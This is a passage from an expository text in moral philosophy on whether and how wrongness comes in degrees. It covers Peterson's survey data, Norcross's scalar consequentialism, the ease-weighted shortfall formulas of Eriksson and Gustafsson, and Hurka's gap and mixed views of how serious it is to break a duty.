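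For Peterson, an action is partly right only when different aspects conflict. If wellbeing were all that mattered, an action would be entirely right if it maximised wellbeing and entirely wrong if it didn't. Frances Howard-Snyder argues that degrees do not depend on having several dimensions, and that an action can be entirely right even if it is wrong on one of them. The drowning case shows why the first point matters. Only the number of lives saved counts there, so on Peterson's account saving six of the ten people is entirely wrong, just like saving none. Yet it is hard to think of a better candidate for a partly right action. Peterson defended his theory against Howard-Snyder, Thomas Schmidt and other critics in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2016), an article with the same title as his book.

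### Evidence from ordinary speech

Peterson has another argument for gradualism, which doesn't require consequentialism. If the way people use a word is a reliable guide to its meaning, and nearly everyone sincerely and persistently talks as if right and wrong come in degrees, then the concepts do come in degrees. To test whether people talk this way, he gave online questionnaires to 715 students in engineering ethics classes at Texas A&M University in 2019, 578 students in the same kind of class in 2020, and 182 Americans who had voted in the 2016 election.

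One task asked people how far they agreed with general statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Not everyone saw every statement. The averages were as follows:

| What comes in degrees | Students, 2019 | Students, 2020 | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rightness and wrongness | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Truth in mathematics | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Colours | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

People clearly see morality as more like colour than like mathematics, but it is less clear what they agreed to. The statement about morality combined the claims that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, that the boundary between right and wrong actions is not always sharp, and that some actions are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Someone who accepted only Hurka's view, or who thought only that "wrong" is vague, could have agreed with much of it.

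Another task asked for a judgement about lying when a lie would have the best consequences. The gradualist answer was that this is sometimes right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. In the first study, which offered four answers, 88.2 per cent chose it, compared with 75.0 per cent in the second study, which offered five, and 58.9 per cent in the third, which offered six. Peterson suggests that people spread out when they have more answers to choose from. That is plausible, but the third study also used a different population, so the last fall may not be due to the extra answer alone. The gradualist answer was still the most popular each time. No more than 5.8 per cent chose an answer expressing Hurka's view, which was included in the second study, while about 17.8 per cent chose a relativist answer in the third.

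Answers about particular actions varied, but in a sensible way. In the first study, 91.3 per cent said it was simply wrong to lie about one's qualifications to get a job. But 69.3 per cent gave the gradualist answer about a man who drives 15 miles per hour over the limit to get his wife to hospital when she is in severe pain but not in danger. The figure was 71.5 per cent for an airline captain who lies to passengers about failing engines to prevent panic.

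These results depend heavily on how Peterson asked the question. In the third study, he described a woman who exaggerates the benefits of a COVID vaccine to persuade her 80-year-old father to take it. In the group that chose from a list of answers, 46.5 per cent picked the gradualist one. When another group wrote their own answers, 16.1 per cent expressed a gradualist conclusion.

Peterson also tried answers whose wording separated the reasons for and against an action from the verdict "on balance". Gradualist answers fell from 49.5 to 12.6 per cent for the speeding husband, and from 55.8 to 19.5 per cent for the captain. He sees no obvious explanation. One possible explanation is a hypothesis he rejects elsewhere, that many people who choose "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" only mean that the action is right in one respect and wrong in another. These people could give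 a plain verdict once the answers stated the reasons on both sides. But this doesn't explain why gradualist answers about the lying job applicant rose from 10.5 to 27.6 per cent.

Peterson also had people rate how similar pairs of actions were, without using words for degrees. The ratings placed the actions that had received gradualist answers between the clearly right and the clearly wrong ones. But he concedes that this result alone also fits a view on which "right" and "wrong" work like "hot" and "cold", where one cold thing can be colder than another but nothing is a bit of both.

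Even perfect data on usage would support only the first half of gradualism. Peterson himself uses the example of unicorns, which don't exist even though people can share a clear concept of them. Similarly, competent speakers could have a concept of a partly right action even if every action is in fact either right or wrong. People can also agree on a mistaken moral view, as Norcross notes of the old belief that women have a lower moral status than men. The surveys can still undermine the claim that "partly right" is a misuse of words.

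A defender of plain verdicts may reply that "right" is a technical term in moral theories, as "heat" is in physics. Peterson asks what use a technical term would be if it were less precise than the ordinary one. One answer is that the verdict serves to settle what to do, and a theory's account of the reasons can express the finer distinctions.

### Better and worse without right and wrong

In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross addresses people already attracted to consequentialism. They think an action's rightness depends on how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is a matter of degree. He sees no reason for them to add a threshold at which actions turn from wrong to right.

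Suppose that Smith and Jones must each give at least $10,000 to charity. Smith is undecided between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. You have time to persuade only one of them to give the larger sum. Persuading Smith would raise an extra $1,000 and make his action right rather than wrong. Persuading Jones would raise an extra $1,001, but his action would still be wrong. If the line between right and wrong mattered at all, it should surely matter more than the extra dollar, yet Norcross thinks that no utilitarian would consider it more important to persuade Smith.

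Norcross concludes that, once we know how good each option is compared with the others, there is no further fact about which one is right. His theory, *scalar consequentialism*, makes no demands, so it can't be too demanding. He argues that it can still guide people, because reasons also come in degrees. For example, the judgement that cauliflower is better for you than pizza influences you more or less depending on how much better you think it is. He allows that talk of right and wrong may be useful in everyday life, but treats that as a question for empirical research.

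Kagan, discussing a similar example in Norcross's later book, is not persuaded. He notes that the example makes little sense for a maximiser, who could not say that Jones need give only 10 per cent if giving 12 would do more good. He therefore changes the numbers so that the best amount is 15 per cent for Jones and 10 for Smith. Even then, he argues, the example shows only that *you* have no stronger reason to persuade Smith. It should still matter to Smith whether he does the right thing. Calling an action wrong, unlike calling it worse than another, means that it is a mistake and that the reasons against it are decisive.

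Kagan's other main point is that a ranking of actions is compatible with a verdict on each. If the best amount to give is $1,000, a maximiser can say that giving $500 and giving $100 are both wrong and that giving $100 is worse. This seems correct, so a scale is not by itself an argument against verdicts. Norcross could still ask what makes a reason decisive, beyond being stronger than the others. Kagan leaves that open because maximisers and those who require only *enough* good disagree about it.

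Kagan also finds it unclear how much Norcross means to give up. Norcross says that consequentialists should not use the notions of right and wrong, but also proposes an account of when we can truly call an action right. Roughly, the action must have results at least as good as those of some alternative that the conversation makes relevant. Kagan replies that if Norcross only means that rightness is not *fundamental* to consequentialism, a maximiser could agree and then add a maximising account of rightness.

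Sinhababu avoids this difficulty by keeping rightness from the start and making it a matter of degree. He compares "right" with "tall". Only a building's height makes it tall, but how high it must be to count as tall depends on the context, so a seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Likewise, someone who gives 40 per cent of his income to charity does the right thing compared with most people. But if we are considering only whether he should give 40 or 50 per cent, it is tempting to say that 50 is right and 40 is not.

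Rob Lawlor objected to Norcross that something that comes in degrees can determine something that doesn't. In the long jump, distances vary continuously, but winning by a greater distance doesn't make someone more of a winner. Sinhababu agrees, but he starts instead from the ordinary judgement that some wrong options are far more wrong than others, and argues that a theory needs something continuous to explain it. English has no "righter", but he reports that Croatian has single words for "righter" and "rightest". His argument is good evidence that *something* about wrong actions comes in degrees, but it doesn't show that wrongness itself does, because Hurka's notion of seriousness would explain the same judgements.

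### What each view would measure

The original rescue shows how differently the three views would use a measure, if each life counts equally:

| Action | Hurka | Peterson | Norcross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save ten | Right, so no degree of seriousness | Entirely right | Best |
| Save six | Wrong | Entirely wrong | Worse than the best by 4 |
| Save none | More seriously wrong | Entirely wrong | Worse than the best by 10 |

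Hurka first finds the line between right and wrong, and then measures only the actions on the wrong side of it. If the agent may stop after saving eight people because reaching the last two would be too dangerous, saving eight isn't wrong and so has no degree of seriousness.

Norcross's measure compares options with one another, so an interval scale for the value of outcomes is enough, without a zero point or a line between right and wrong. The measure would apply to saving eight in the same way as to saving six, once the value of each outcome included the danger to the agent. Sinhababu could use the same scale, with the context determining how high on it an action must be for us to call it right.

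Peterson's measure would run from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely right, and the agent would learn something new from it only where moral aspects conflict. Because both ends of the scale are fixed, the measure doesn't show how much is at stake. A white lie and a decision to go to war could each be right to degree 0.5. Peterson's theory therefore includes a second quantity, the *strength* of an aspect, to represent how much more depends on the war.

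## Shortfall from the best available option

If an action is wrong whenever an alternative would have had better results, a natural way to measure how wrong it is would be to count the value it loses. Gustafsson starts from this idea. He writes *V*(*x*) for the value of an option's consequences and *W*(*x*) for its degree of wrongness:

*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*y*) − *V*(*x*)}, where *y* can be any option in the set

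In words, the wrongness of *x* is the largest result of subtracting the value of *x* from the value of each option, including *x* itself. The best option always scores 0, and no option scores less. If three options are worth 100, 99 and 0, they score 0, 1 and 100 respectively, so the second and third are both wrong, but the third is a hundred times as wrong as the second.

Gustafsson thinks this is the simplest formula that fits such judgements, though not the only one. One rival would grade a wrong action by how bad its results are, regardless of the alternatives. Björn Eriksson (1996) gives an example that counts against this rival in *Utilitarism för syndare* ("Utilitarianism for Sinners"). A chooses between outcomes worth 100 and 10, B between 11 and 10, and C between 101 and 100, and each takes the worse one. A's action seems the most wrong, while B's and C's seem equally wrong. The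 shortfalls of 90, 1 and 1 match these judgements, but the rival would grade A's and B's actions as equally wrong because both result in an outcome worth 10.

Another rival measure is the gap in value between the best option and the second best. In his dissertation, *Heavy Duty* (1994), Eriksson used this gap to measure how strong an obligation is, and graded wrong actions by the strength of the obligation they break. Tersman (1995) pointed out in a review that the second-best option is usually almost as good as the best, if only because one can do the same thing in a slightly different way. Nearly every obligation would then be weak, and even a disastrous choice would be only slightly wrong. If the options were worth 0, −1 and −100, choosing either of the last two would be equally wrong, because both choices break the same obligation.

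### Expected shortfall and expected value

Jill's drugs came out in the same order by expected value as by expected shortfall. The two orders always agree when the agent has the same options in every state of the world. To prove it, let *M*(*s*) be the value of the best option in state *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of that state. The shortfall of option *a* in state *s* is *M*(*s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*). Multiplying by the probabilities and adding up over all the states (the sign Σ means "add up") gives:

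expected shortfall of *a* = Σ *p*(*s*)[*M*(*s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*)*M*(*s*) − Σ *p*(*s*)*V*(*a*, *s*)

The first sum on the right is the value an agent could expect if they always chose the option that is in fact best. It doesn't contain *a*, so it is the same for every option. The second sum is the expected value of *a*. Expected shortfall is therefore a constant minus expected value, so the option with the lowest expected shortfall has the highest expected value. In Jill's case the constant is 50, the value of a complete cure.

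The proof assumes that the agent's choice affects neither the probabilities of the states nor the value of the best option in each. Without the second assumption, the two rules can disagree, as they do about the rescuer whose boat may break down. Losing the boat would lower both tomorrow's shortfall and the number of people saved.

The proof also assumes that wrongness grows in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose there are two equally likely states. One gamble yields 100 in the first state and 0 in the second, another gamble yields the reverse, and a safe option yields 45 in both. Each gamble has a higher expected value than the safe option, 50 against 45, and a lower expected shortfall, 50 against 55. But if wrongness were the square of the shortfall, each gamble would have an expected wrongness of 5,000 and the safe option only 3,025, so the measure would favor the safe option despite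 its lower expected value. A consequentialist would then have to explain why anyone should accept a lower expected value to avoid a large shortfall, if the values already include everything that matters about the outcomes.

When the assumptions hold, the measure adds nothing to an agent's choice. Eriksson thinks people often have reason to believe that none of the actions they are seriously considering is right, and that it is then sensible to use the measure to find which loses the least value. This is good advice, but the action that loses the least value also produces the most, so the agent could identify it from the values alone.

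The measure is more informative when we compare different choices, because the value of the best available option is no longer constant. Suppose one lifeboat crew saves six of the ten people it could have saved, and another saves all six people within its reach. Both crews produce the same value, but the first crew's shortfall is 4 and the second's is 0. Anyone deciding whom to blame, or reporting on the two rescues, would want to know the shortfalls.

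### How hard it would have been to do better

Blame also seems to depend on how hard it was to do better. In a standard objection to utilitarianism, a soldier can throw himself on a live grenade to save his comrades or dive into a trench to save himself. Throwing himself on the grenade would have the best results, so utilitarianism requires it, yet most people think he is permitted to save himself. Eriksson accepts that diving into the trench is wrong but argues that it is only slightly wrong. He reasons that because it isn't wrong to fail to do what you can't do, it isn't very wrong to fail to do what you could only just have done.

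A formula that includes this needs a number for how easy an option is. Gustafsson uses a scale from 0, for an impossible action, to 1, for one that takes no effort of will. He uses *ease* to mean how easily agents can bring themselves to choose the action, not how likely they are to succeed once they have chosen it. Someone who chose to throw themselves on a landmine would probably succeed, but the choice is extremely hard to make. Eriksson adds that ease must not simply restate the agent's own loss as another number. The value of the outcome already includes that loss, and counting it twice would favour the agent. The loss can still be what makes the action hard.

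Eriksson multiplies each difference in value by the ease *E* of the better option, divided by the ease of the action itself:

*W*(*x*) = max{[*V*(*y*) − *V*(*x*)] × *E*(*y*) ÷ *E*(*x*)}

Suppose someone takes an action worth 10, with an ease of 0.5, when another option was worth 100. If the better option had an ease of only 0.1, the wrongness is 90 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 18. If it had an ease of 0.9, the wrongness is 162.

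The formula compares an action with each better option and takes the highest result, because the best option is not always the most relevant one. Eriksson credits Tersman with a case in which doing nothing useful is worth 0 and has an ease of 0.09, while the best option is worth 100 but has an ease of only 0.01. If we compared the useless action only with the best option, its wrongness would be about 11, even if there were also an option worth 99 with an ease of 0.9. Taking the highest result raises the wrongness to 990 when that easier option is available. Eriksson compares this to buying a garden gnome for 1,000 kronor. How bad the purchase was depends on the alternative that makes it look worst, and the same is true of how wrong an action is.

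Dividing by the action's own ease causes trouble, however. Tersman replied in *Om Erikssons grader av synd* (1997) ("On Eriksson's Degrees of Sin") with these three options:

| Option | Value | Ease | Wrongness by Eriksson's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 101 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nearly best | 100 | 0.001 | 1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 |
| Far worse | 0 | 0.899 | 101 × 0.1 ÷ 0.899 ≈ 11.2 |

The nearly best option loses one unit of value but counts as almost nine times as wrong as the option that loses 101. One possible defence of this result is that a person who took the nearly best option could more easily have done what was right. *Om Erikssons grader av synd* rejects this defence because a utilitarian sees no value in acting rightly for its own sake, and the difference in results is tiny.

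Gustafsson's first correction is to stop dividing by the ease of the action itself:

*W*(*x*) = max{[*V*(*y*) − *V*(*x*)] × *E*(*y*)}

The nearly best option now scores 0.1 and the far worse one 10.1. The new formula also better fits the ordinary consequentialist verdict that an action is wrong if a better option is possible. In the formula's terms, an action is wrong if the extra value multiplied by the ease is above zero for at least one option. The degree of wrongness is then the highest value of this product among the options.

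### Three conditions on the measure

Gustafsson defends three conditions that a consequentialist measure should meet:

- **Dominance.** If one option has better consequences than another in the same situation, it is not more wrong.
- **Supervenience.** If two options in the same situation have equally good consequences, they have the same moral status, and so are equally wrong.
- **Continuity.** However small a change in wrongness one chooses as a limit, there is an improvement to an option's consequences so slight that it changes no option's wrongness by more than that limit.

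Eriksson's formula meets the third condition but breaks the other two. Tersman's table shows how it breaks dominance. To see how it breaks supervenience, suppose that the right option is worth 100 and has an ease of 0.5, and that two wrong options are each worth 10, one with an ease of 0.9 and the other with an ease of 0.1. Eriksson's formula gives the easy wrong option a wrongness of 50 and the hard one 450. Gustafsson's correction gives both 45. He argues that in either case the agent produced 10 units of value when 100 were possible with the same moderate effort, so it makes no difference which wrong option the agent took.

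Rejecting supervenience while keeping the other two conditions is impossible, and we can use Eriksson's two scores to show why. Suppose two options have equally good consequences, but one has a wrongness of 450 and the other 50.

1. Improve the consequences of the more wrong option by a tiny amount. It now has better consequences than the other.
2. By dominance, it can no longer be the more wrong of the two. Scores that were 400 apart must have met or changed places.
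3. At least one of them must therefore have changed by 200 or more.
4. This is so however tiny the improvement was. But by continuity, a small enough improvement would change no score by more than, say, 100.

The same contradiction follows from any difference between the scores of two equally good options, so dominance and continuity together imply supervenience.

Eriksson told Gustafsson that he gladly gives up supervenience. He thinks it is worse to go to extra trouble to act wrongly, when acting rightly would have been easier, than to take an equally bad but easier course. Gustafsson finds no consequentialist basis for this. He suggests such a person might strike us as tragic, or as evil if doing wrong was the aim, but neither judgment concerns how good the results are.

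The disagreement partly reflects what each wants from the measure. Eriksson hoped that degrees of wrongness would track how blameworthy people are, and taking extra trouble to do wrong can be good evidence of a bad motive, but it isn't always. The person who chooses the nearly best option in Tersman's table also does something harder than the right action, and *Om Erikssons grader av synd* questions whether this person deserves more blame than someone who chooses the easy option and produces nothing. So Eriksson's formula seems to get this case wrong even as a guide to blame.

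### Wrongness as an area

Tersman had a second counterexample, which also defeats the corrected formula. An agent can do something worth 1,000 or something worth 0, each with an ease of 0.5, and does the second. The corrected formula gives this a wrongness of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If the agent also has a third option, worth 500 with an ease of 0.99, the wrongness compared with that option is 500 × 0.99 = 495. The formula keeps only the higher result, so the answer is still 500. Yet choosing the option worth 0 seems more wrong when the agent could so easily have done something worth 500.

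Gustafsson (2012), in *Om konsekventialism med grader av fel* ("On Consequentialism with Degrees of Wrongness"), at first did not think so, because the options exclude one another. Suppose you can stay at home, go to the cinema or go to a football match, and missing the film is a worse mistake than missing the match. He couldn't see how staying at home would be worse with both outings on offer than with only the film, since you couldn't have gone to both. He also noted that the numerical example is close to a threshold. If the third option had been worth 506 or more, adding it would have increased the wrongness even on the existing formulas, since 506 × 0.99 is just over 500.

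By 2016 he had changed his mind and proposed a formula that gives the result Tersman wanted:

*W*(*x*) = ∫ max{*E*(*y*) : *V*(*y*) ≥ *z*} d*z*, for *z* from *V*(*x*) up to the value of the best option

The integral is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis shows value, from the value of the action in question to the value of the best option. The height of the curve at each point is the ease of the easiest option that would have produced at least that much value. Since there are only a few options, the curve is step-shaped, and the area under it is the sum of the areas of a few rectangles.

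With two options, the agent can reach levels between 0 and 1,000 only by taking the best option, which has an ease of 0.5. The area is one rectangle, 1,000 wide and 0.5 high, so the wrongness is 500. With three options, the agent can reach any level up to 500 with an ease of 0.99, and any level above that with an ease of 0.5. The area, and so the wrongness, is 500 × 0.99 + 500 × 0.5 = 745.

| Formula | Two options | Three options |
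|---|---|---|
| Eriksson's | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gustafsson's correction | 500 | 500 |
| Area under the curve | 500 | 745 |

Gustafsson explains the increase by saying that the agent breaks two obligations. One is to produce at least 1,000 units of value, which is equally hard in both cases. The other is to produce at least 500, which the third option makes much easier.

This largely answers his own earlier objection. The formula counts each unit of lost value once, weighted by the easiest way of securing it, rather than adding the missed opportunities together, which would have given 500 + 495 = 995. A critic could still insist that the agent failed to do just one thing and that we should compare the action only with that, but would then have to accept that a very easy and very useful alternative can make no difference.

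The area meets all three conditions. Within a situation, the curve is the same for every action, and only the starting point differs. Actions with equally good consequences start at the same point, so their areas are equal. A better action starts further to the right, so its area can't be larger. Improving an action slightly cuts only a thin strip off its own area and can add at most a thin strip to any other. If every option has an ease of 1, the curve has a constant height of 1 and the area equals the shortfall.

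One objection is that the agent in Tersman's case has no excuse even without the third option, since the best option was no harder than the one the agent took. Gustafsson replies that if lacking such an excuse made an action more wrong, a hard wrong action would be more wrong than an easy one with the same consequences, which supervenience rules out.

### What difficulty changes

Every option has an ease above zero, so on the area formula a better option is always less wrong than a worse one in the same situation, and difficulty affects only the size of the gap. An agent who has ruled out the right option and wants the least wrong of the rest will therefore make the same choice on the area formula as on the basic one. Difficulty can change which action is more wrong only when we compare actions from different situations, or when the agent is unsure of the facts.

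In both cases, the measure could be mistaken for advice. Tersman's review compares two agents. One can produce 10 units of value or none, and producing 10 has an ease of 0.5. The other can produce 9 or none, and producing 9 has an ease of 0.6. If both produce nothing, the first has done a wrong of 5 and the second a wrong of 5.4. But if an onlooker could get only one of them to act rightly, a utilitarian would surely prefer the first, who would produce more value. Tersman was criticising Eriksson's first theory, but the area formula gives the same figures.

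Uncertainty creates a similar problem for the agent. Suppose a hard option, with an ease of 0.1, yields 100 in one state and 0 in another, equally likely state. An effortless option, with an ease of 1, yields 0 in the first state and 50 in the second. The hard option has an expected value of 50 and the effortless one 25. In the first state, the effortless option is wrong by 100 × 0.1 = 10. In the second, the hard option is wrong by 50 × 1 = 50. The expected wrongness is therefore 5 for the effortless option and 25 for the hard one, so someone who minimised it would take the effortless option and expect to do half as much good. Minimising expected wrongness is no longer equivalent to maximising expected value, because the formula discounts value that is hard to secure. That discount may be reasonable when we judge what someone has done, but an agent who is still deciding shouldn't treat a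 lack of willpower as a reason to do less good.

Eriksson recognizes that a utilitarian has little reason to care about difficulty when making a decision. He offers an indirect reason: an act's difficulty is evidence that one won't do it, so it is unwise to make plans that depend on doing something very hard later. His other suggestions concern judging people afterwards. Those who think that punishment should fit the crime usually start from the harm done and then allow for mitigating circumstances. Eriksson wonders whether all mitigating circumstances are things that made it hard to refrain from the crime. If so, a single formula could combine them with the harm.

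He also likes what the view implies about conscience. People find it hard to do what repels them, so if convicting an innocent person were the only way to stop a riot, and would have the best results, a judge horrified by the idea would act less wrongly by refusing than a judge who felt nothing. Conscience therefore affects how wrong a wrong action is, but not which actions are right.

However, if repulsion makes a wrong less serious, so should anything else that keeps a person from choosing the best option, including cowardice and spite. What a person believes also affects how hard an action is. In his review, Tersman imagines that someone lies to the soldier and says the grenade is harmless, which would make it easy for him to throw himself on it. Tersman uses the case against Eriksson's claim that people who can't summon the will to do something have no obligation to do it, but it is an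 equal problem for the view that ease affects how wrong an action is. If the lie raised the ease from 0.05 to 0.95, failing to cover the grenade would become nineteen times as wrong, although the deceived soldier has a better excuse than one who knew the grenade was dangerous.

*Om Erikssons grader av synd* also asks where numbers for difficulty could come from. People know what it is to eat a good dinner gladly and to put off the washing-up, but not what it would mean for an action to have an ease of 0.1 instead of 0.2 or 0.01. If this makes our intuitions about Tersman's cases unreliable, then intuitions can't support the formula either, and it is hard to see what else could. The problem is serious for Gustafsson's formula because multiplying ease by value requires a ratio scale for ease.

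### Measuring from the least the agent may do

Eriksson still counts the soldier's dive into the trench as wrong. He proposes to explain heroism by where *blame* begins among wrong actions. On his proposal, a heroic action produces far more value than some much less demanding alternative that is wrong but not bad enough to deserve blame. Someone who thinks the soldier does nothing wrong needs a different baseline.

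*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* describes a simple case in which agents have a duty to promote everyone's happiness but also a permission to pursue their own. When the two are weighed, an agent may choose one unit of happiness for himself over up to five units for others, but not over more than five. He keeps one unit when he could have given others ten. How serious is the wrong?

Counting only what the others lost gives a shortfall of 10. The basic formula gives 10 − 1 = 9, since the agent's own unit counts as much as anyone else's. Hurka's answer is 5, because the agent was permitted to withhold up to five units from others to get one for himself, so only the five units beyond that count. Hurka measures from the least the agent was permitted to do for others, which is to give them five units, even though that was not one of his options.

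This baseline has an advantage near the line between right and wrong. If the others would gain exactly five units, keeping the one unit is permissible. If they would gain 5.1, keeping it is wrong, and Hurka's method measures the wrong as 0.1. Measured from the best option, the wrong would be 5.1 − 1 = 4.1, so an extra tenth of a unit for the others would turn a permissible choice into a fairly serious wrong.

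One can turn Hurka's answer into a general rule. Each alternative's score is the extra good it would do for others, minus five times any loss to the agent or plus any gain to the agent. The highest score is the seriousness of the wrong, and if no score is above zero, the action is permissible. In Hurka's case this gives 10 − (5 × 1) = 5.

The rule conflicts with dominance. Suppose Olsen's burning house contains two children, and anyone who goes in can save both for the same burns as saving one. Each child's life is worth 100 units, and the burns are a loss of 40 to the agent. Staying outside is permissible, because saving both children would do 200 units of good, which is exactly five times the agent's loss. Saving only one child is a wrong of 100, because the agent could have saved the other without further burns. Saving one child is still better than staying outside, since it produces 60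 units of value after subtracting the burns and staying outside produces none, yet the rule counts it as more wrong.

Many people would accept both verdicts, and find it outrageous to leave the second child behind. But they would hardly want someone determined not to save both children to stay outside because doing so would be less wrong. A consequentialist who insists on dominance has to reject one of the verdicts. Someone who accepts both has to stop using the measure to rank options, at least when one option goes beyond duty.

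### Good enough

*Satisficing* views also place the line below the best option, but they base it on how good the outcome is, regardless of how much the agent must sacrifice. An option is permissible if it is good enough, and the seriousness of a wrong is how far the action falls below that line. Both therefore depend on what counts as good enough. The table shows where the line falls under three possible rules if an agent could save at most six, ten or a hundred people.

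| Rule | Six can be saved | Ten can be saved | A hundred can be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save seven, or everyone if there are fewer | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Come within three of the best option | 3 | 7 | 97 |
| Achieve 70 per cent of the best option | 4.2 | 7 | 70 |

In the original rescue, with ten people in the water, saving six is a wrong of 1 by all three rules. With a hundred people, it is a wrong of 1 by the first rule, 91 by the second and 64 by the third. The first rule is very lenient in a disaster, and the second allows almost no shortfall. The third requires a ratio scale for value.

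None of these lines preserves the equivalence with expected value, because exceeding the line in one state can't make up for falling short of it in another. Suppose a hundred people are drowning and the line is set at seven lives saved. One plan is certain to save seven people. Another has a 90 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. The safe plan's expected shortfall is 0, and the risky plan's is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Minimising expected shortfall would therefore mean choosing the safe plan, even though the risky plan would save ninety people on average.

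A satisficing measure respects dominance. If saving one child is better than staying outside, and staying outside is good enough, then saving one is good enough too. But under this measure, there is nothing wrong with leaving the second child behind, even though the agent could have saved that child without any further sacrifice.

The baselines also differ on which actions are supererogatory, or beyond duty. If we measure from the best option, no action is, because anything less than the best is wrong. On a satisficing view, every action above the threshold is supererogatory, even if it takes no extra effort. If the threshold is seven rescues and the agent could rescue all ten people as easily as seven, rescuing the other three would be supererogatory. A baseline like Hurka's allows supererogation only where doing more would require a sacrifice from the agent.

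With either of these lower baselines, an adequate action and a heroic one both have a wrongness of zero. Recording the difference requires a second number. On a satisficing view, this could be the amount of value above the baseline. On Hurka's view, it would also have to reflect what the agent gave up. If two people each give up one unit of happiness, and one gives others three units while the other gives them four, both have done more than was required and the second has done more good. It isn't obvious whether the extra good or the sacrifice should count for more.

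## How serious it is to break a duty

A shortfall measures how much good an agent failed to do, but theft and murder are worse than doing too little good. Most people think the duties not to steal and not to kill hold even when breaking them would have somewhat better results. Philosophers call such duties *deontological*, and call duties to produce good results *consequentialist*. If an action breaks one duty of either kind and fulfils none, the strength of that duty is the obvious measure of how serious the wrong is. But many wrong actions also fulfil a duty that is too weak to justify them.

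### The strength of a duty and the gap between duties

*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* compares two ways of grading these actions. On the *absolute-strength view*, the seriousness of a wrong is the strength of the duty it breaks. On the *gap view*, it is the strength of the duty it breaks minus the strength of the duty it fulfils. The two views can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders:

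| Action | Duty broken | Duty fulfilled | Seriousness by absolute strength | Seriousness by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The drowning case favours the gap view. If each life adds one unit to the strength of the duty, saving six people instead of ten is a wrong of 4 on the gap view and 10 on the absolute-strength view. Saving nobody is also a wrong of 10 on the absolute-strength view, so that view treats a partial failure as a complete one. Hurka finds this especially hard to believe if the six were among the ten, since the agent then did part of what the duty required. He thinks it is also mistaken if the six were in a different lake and the agent chose them because rescuing them took less time.

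The gap between what someone does and what duty requires must be measured as an amount rather than a proportion. Someone who gives away one sweet when they should give two leaves half of their duty undone, while someone who saves six people when they should save ten leaves only two-fifths undone. If proportion determined seriousness, keeping the sweet would be a more serious wrong than failing to save four people.

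Hurka is less confident about the gap view when an action breaks a deontological duty. Suppose someone steals money and uses it to pay a debt to a third person. If the duty not to steal has a strength of 10 and the duty to pay the debt has a strength of 9, the gap view makes this theft only a tenth as serious as a theft that fulfils no duty. Hurka doubts that paying the debt makes nearly that much difference.

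Hurka says the same of two well-known cases about killing. In one, a doctor kidnaps and kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients. In the other, someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from hitting five people. Saving five lives fulfils a strong duty, so on the gap view both killings should be much less serious than an ordinary murder. Yet it seems wrong for the killers to feel much less guilt, and he expects a court would impose the standard punishment for murder with only minor mitigation. The push itself saves the five, whereas the doctor's killing only makes it possible to save the patients later. This difference doesn't explain the judgement, because deontologists have not treated the push as the lesser wrong.

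Excessive self-defence raises a similar question about permissions. Suppose an attacker threatens 10 units of harm, and the victim may inflict up to 12 in defence but deliberately inflicts 24. Subtracting the permissible harm would halve the seriousness of the wrong. Hurka finds this doubtful if the victim acted in cold blood. He notes that the legal scholars Mitchell Berman and Ian Farrell defend a gap view of such cases, but would reduce the charge from murder to manslaughter only if the killer was also emotionally aroused. Their proposal therefore leaves it unclear how much the permission alone reduces the wrong.

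Agamemnon's dilemma is the most extreme example. His duties to his daughter and to the fleet are equally strong, so the gap between them is zero whichever he breaks. The playwright Aeschylus and the philosopher Bernard Williams both regard his killing of his daughter as horribly wrong. Hurka doesn't rely much on this case, partly because such dilemmas may arise only in moral views on which duties make actions wrong without being weighed against each other.

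### Combining the two views

The absolute-strength view has its own problem with killing. Suppose again that it takes at least twenty lives to justify killing an innocent person. On this view, a doctor who kills one person to save nineteen does just as serious a wrong as a doctor who kills to save two, or to save nobody. Hurka thinks these killings differ in seriousness, even if all the doctors kill only for pay and the one who saves nineteen knows it is wrong. He adds these conditions to rule out the explanations that the first doctor has a better motive or that it's hard to know exactly where the line is.

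He therefore proposes a *mixed view*, which gives some weight to the strength of the duty and some to the gap. If *D* is the strength of the duty broken, *F* is the strength of the duty fulfilled, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, we can write the seriousness of the wrong as:

*S* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)(*D* − *F*) = *D* − (1 − *w*)*F*

A weight of 1 gives the absolute-strength view and a weight of 0 gives the gap view. With any weight in between, fulfilling one duty makes breaking the other less serious, but by less than the full strength of the duty fulfilled. Hurka uses the gap alone for consequentialist duties and the mixed view for deontological ones, but doesn't settle on a particular weight.

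With a threshold of twenty lives, the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save twenty lives, so the table sets *D* at 20. The table also gives the mixed view a weight of one half.

| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Five | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Nineteen | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Twenty | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

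On the mixed view, each extra life up to the nineteenth reduces the seriousness of the killing by only half a unit. The twentieth makes the killing permissible, so its seriousness drops from 10.5 units to zero. On the gap view, every life, including the twentieth, reduces the seriousness by one unit.

The jump occurs because the strength of the duty not to kill contributes to the seriousness of a killing only if the killing is wrong. Killing to save two people and killing to save three both break that duty, so its strength cancels out when we compare them, but not when we compare a wrong killing with a permissible one. The size of the jump depends on the duty. With the same weight, breaking a promise of strength 2 for slightly too little good would be a wrong of just over 1. Hurka adds that an action's wrongness need not be a further reason against doing it. The reasons against it can be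 the same as before, but because they outweigh the reasons for it, the strength of the duty affects how serious the wrong is.

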